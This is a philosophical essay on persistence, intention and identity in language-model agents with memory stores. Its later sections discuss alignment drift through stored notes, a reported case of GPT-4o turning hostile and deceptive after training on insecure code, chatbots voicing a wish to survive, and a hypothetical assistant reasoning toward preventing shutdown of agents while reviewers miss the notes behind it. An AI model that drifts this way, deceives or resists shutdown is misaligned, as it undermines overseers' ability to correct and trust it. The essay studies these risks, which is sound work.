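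Beckmann and Butlin give the best reason for thinking that a new model is a new mind. A language model computes internal vectors for each token it reads and uses them to produce later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, the 101st token draws on the 100 before it through 64,000 separate links. Some of the vectors represent plans. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and Claude ended the line with that word.

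If another model had taken over after the words "His hunger", it would have received the words but not the plan for ending the line, and might have ended it with "habit". But when the same model moves to another server, it normally rereads the transcript and rebuilds almost exactly the same internal states. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that one mind can persist through a conversation when the server changes, but that a change of model probably brings a new mind.

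The argument is also a problem for memory stores. A model needs the whole transcript to rebuild the same states, but Thursday's session may start with only a line about the form. Even the same model would then compute quite different states from those it had on Monday. By this standard, an ordinary store does little to join the two sessions into one mind, whichever model reads it. A harness that reloaded a complete log would do better, until the log outgrew the context window.

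The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that even a single conversation lacks the right kind of continuity, because only a textual record passes from one step to the next. On his view, users who sense a lasting companion are under an illusion. He compares this to a doctor taking over a colleague's patient and reading the notes. Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that two runs of the same model are more alike than two doctors. If the second doctor had all the first one's memories and dispositions, people might well regard the two as psychologically continuous.

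This reply doesn't cover a change of model, so Keeling and Street add another reply. They argue that the character a user talks to emerges from the exchange between user and model, rather than existing inside any model. They count it as real if attributing beliefs and goals to it predicts the exchange better than any manageable description of the computation could. Such a character could persist through several changes of model.

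Keeling and Street's test, in the case of the form, is whether someone can predict on Tuesday that the assistant will post it when Maria signs, without knowing which model will be running. Often they could. But agents with the same store of intentions did better on PM-Bench with some models than with others, so a prediction that suits one model may be too optimistic for another. Keeling and Street's argument also relies on a user and a model each trying to anticipate the other, so it is weaker for an agent that works alone for days.

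### One model with two stores

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating language-model agents as normal agents. They say a normal agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, last through a session, persist from one session to another, and avoid contradicting itself. They think four features of language models undermine these conditions: the models retain nothing between calls, choose words partly at random, react strongly to small changes in wording, and deal with the world only through text.

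Perrier and Bennett argue that a memory store doesn't solve any of these problems, because it only adds more text to the next call. They think it also creates a new one, since it's unclear whether one model running with two stores is two agents or two views of one system.

Whether two assistants with separate stores are one agent seems easier to answer than Beckmann and Butlin suggest. An assistant with Maria's form in its store and another with Tom's invoices can make incompatible appointments without either making a mistake, just as two people can. The question is harder if the stores overlap, for example because both assistants read a shared file of the office's policies. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the view that the individual is a model together with a persona, a stable character such as the helpful assistant. On that view, both assistants might be the same mind with different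 information.

Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people and companies are inconsistent too. They reply that a person persists however anyone describes her, and that a company persists through reliable legal practices. The company example weakens their case, because rules like Zhao and Zhao's could help an assistant persist as company law helps a firm. Randomness is also less damaging than it looks, because an assistant that would word its email to Maria differently each time can still reliably post the form.

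Their point about wording is harder to answer. If an irrelevant change to a request can make the assistant abandon the form, it is doubtful that the assistant has a stable goal, even with a perfect memory store. For this reason, *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) treats stable goals as a separate requirement from memory. Its five conditions for a lasting agent include both a lasting memory and goals that resist pressure from the immediate conversation.

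### Goals written in plain language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, are more willing to attribute goals to such systems. They describe language agents as programs that repeatedly call a model, with goals stored as readable text. These agents plan how to achieve their goals given their beliefs, and revise the plans as they go. Because the agents function as though they had beliefs and desires, an observer can predict their behavior as she would a person's.

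Perrier and Bennett would say that a goal kept in the memory store is still only more context. This objection is weaker on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account, where what matters is the stored text's function, not its location. Clark and Chalmers argued the same way about Otto's notebook.

A researcher can test whether a stored goal guides an agent by changing the goal. If the researcher replaced "Maria" with "Tom" in the file, an assistant guided by the file should start waiting for Tom. If it took its instructions from somewhere else, it might keep waiting for Maria. In a similar test, PRO-MEMORY's scores barely fell without its pending intentions, so they probably weren't the main source of its performance.

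### The four capacities in a model with a store

An agent that keeps its intentions in writing needs the four capacities inferred earlier from the arguments about notebooks. The model and the harness supply different parts of them.

| Capacity | What the model supplies | What the harness supplies | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an intention long enough to write it down | Recognises the commitment and writes the entry | Keeps the request in the context window meanwhile | Whether the model notices commitments nobody has labelled as such |
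| Consult the record when it is relevant | Searches, if it has reason to | Can load the record at every call or at a set time | Whether a search finds the right entry |
| Give the record weight | Follows instructions, as its training encourages | Can mark an entry as an instruction or as mere information | Whether the entry prevails over other text, and whether it should |
| Hold the recovered intention until it is carried out | Carries it through a single call | Sends it again with each later call | Whether it still guides the tenth step of a long task |

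People with severe amnesia struggle most with the second capacity, but a harness can supply much of it because software can open a file every time. With the third capacity, a model's problem is almost the reverse of Clive Wearing's, since it may follow an entry that a stranger planted, whereas he rejected entries he had written himself.

An agent can also consult its records regularly and still never have a whole intention available in a single call. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, count a stored item as active only if it can affect the current call. Suppose the assistant must post the form, but only after Maria signs, and must not show it to anyone else. If a search returns a different one of these three items at each of three calls, the assistant could answer a question about each item correctly but might still post the form unsigned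 at the first call.

They propose two scores to detect this. The first is the share of time periods in which every item is active at some point, and the second is the share in which all items are active at once. The assistant in the example would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Even a perfect second score would not be enough, since GPT-4o had the remark about the cello in its context window and still often failed to give the reminder.

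*Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent called Ada that avoids scattering its identity in this way. Ada runs on Claude Sonnet with unchanged weights. Its harness adds a document to every session that lists eleven values and describes how each can go wrong, and it repeats one fixed sentence at every call. This works for a short list of values, but a harness could not do the same with every errand of a busy year, because the list would fill the context window.

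### Keeping an intention or deciding again

Ada's harness gives the model the same values at every call, and many harnesses repeat a goal in the same way. Grünbaum's argument about notes implies that the model only receives a message and has to decide at each call whether to act on it.

That description fits some calls better than others. If the goal arrives as an instruction, the model usually starts on the next step without considering whether to pursue the goal, like someone who habitually does what her diary lists. If it arrives as a report that the user wanted the form posted on Monday, the model has more reason to ask whether the user still wants that. It may therefore be better to test which questions the model treats as open than whether it rereads the goal. An assistant that considers only *how* to post the form is treating the decision to post it as settled, which Bratman thinks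 is part of having an intention.

If a goal is present at every call, the assistant can refuse an errand that would clash with it, so the goal can shape its other plans as a remembered commitment does for a person. If the harness retrieves the goal only on Thursday, the assistant can't take it into account when planning errands before then.

Rereading still differs from remembering in that a goal the model disregards at one call remains in the file for the next. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of disregarding the goal at each call, independently of the others. The chance that it never does so over 50 calls is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. A person who lost an intention that easily would seldom finish anything, but the model may take up the goal again at the next call, as long as it has done nothing irreversible in between.

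Between calls, the commitment exists only in the store and in the harness's rule for loading it, so the model alone can't keep it. If anything keeps it, the whole system does. Someone who identifies the agent with a virtual instance would have to say that the agent running on Thursday inherits the intention from a different agent that ran on Monday.

### Whose intention it is

The assistant may intend to post the form even though the user decided that it should. People often form intentions because someone asked them to. An office worker who agrees to post a form at her manager's request intends to post it.

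The worker also has to decide what the manager left open, such as which postbox to use and what to do if Maria is away. An assistant that makes such decisions and keeps to them has at least something that functions like its own intention about how to do the task. This is less true of an assistant that performs each step as the harness specifies, like the mason who put every stone where the foreman pointed.

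*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have intentions of the right kind. If so, "post the form" might mean something when the user types it into the memory file and nothing when the model does, though either entry could still lead the model to post the form. The argument counts against treating the model's notes as messages from an earlier self, but it leaves open whether the notes can organise behaviour as a plan does.

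### How memory can change what a system aims at

Developers try to give a model suitable goals in training, and test it before release. The fit between a system's goals and those its developers or users want it to have is called alignment. A memory store keeps changing after these tests. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that what a system learns this way can alter its alignment although its weights stay the same. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of abilities that people have.)

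Herd's main example is a system trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. While working on something else, it concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people, and saves this conclusion. Its values stay the same, but it now applies them to different beings. He compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian.

The same thing could happen on a small scale with the form. If the assistant once sent an unsigned form without consequence and noted that "the office accepts forms without a signature", it might stop waiting for Maria. Its instruction to post the form properly would be the same, but it would now treat sending an unsigned form as following that instruction.

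A second route is reflection. An agent that keeps reviewing its beliefs and values may try to make them consistent and save the result. Herd calls this "value crystallization" and thinks it could improve or damage alignment. The outcome might depend heavily on which conflicts the agent resolves first.

Developers could try to block learning that affects values, but Herd doubts they can separate it from the learning that makes memory useful. A note about which folder to use for reports and a note that AI agents are a kind of person are both single sentences in a memory store. An agent that could save neither kind of note would have to solve the same problems every day.

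Herd's argument better supports a claim about what could happen than one about what does. He cites chatbots that said they were self-aware and wanted to survive, and long exchanges between models that ended in radical statements, but he did not try to reproduce either. The long exchanges needed no lasting store, so memory may not have caused the chatbots' statements either. He suggests giving an agent a store in a simulated, text-only world and watching whether its values shift, which would be fairly cheap.

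The evidence is firmer for further training, in which developers write new information into the model's weights and which Herd counts as another kind of memory. Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments in which researchers trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples of insecure code. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, while versions trained on secure code did not. Training in a narrow skill had changed the model's character. This shows that developers can't always predict what a system will learn from an addition by looking at the addition alone, though it doesn't show that notes in a file would have such a broad effect.

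### Inspecting and correcting the record

A developer can read and change written records more easily than a model's weights or a person's memory. If she finds the note about unsigned forms, she can delete it, restore last week's version of the store, and see whether the assistant goes back to waiting for Maria. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini regard readable goals as a reason to expect language agents to be safer than other powerful AI.

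A reviewer first has to find the harmful note. Few people would check on an assistant by reading notes as long as the ones Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept while playing Pokémon. Software can search for suspicious entries, but the harmful ones may look ordinary. An assistant might save "Switching off an agent ends its work" in March and "Some AI agents count as people" in June. A reviewer could approve each entry, and the assistant might still conclude from the two together that it should prevent people from switching off other agents.

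The words in a store may also not have their usual effect. A harness could store the opposite of every task and reverse it on reading, so that "don't post the form" led the assistant to post it. Anyone who could read the harness's code would easily work this out, but it is much harder to work out how a model interprets an ordinary word such as "urgent", because the interpretation depends on its weights. Some plans, such as Claude's choice of "rabbit", never reach the store.

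Correcting a note doesn't undo what the assistant has already done because of it, or change copies of the note in other stores. Developers also have to inspect the store again when the model changes, because a new model may act differently on the same records. Zhao and Zhao's agents can move to a new model with every record intact, but the new model may treat "post it as soon as possible" as permission to skip the signature, even though the old one did not.
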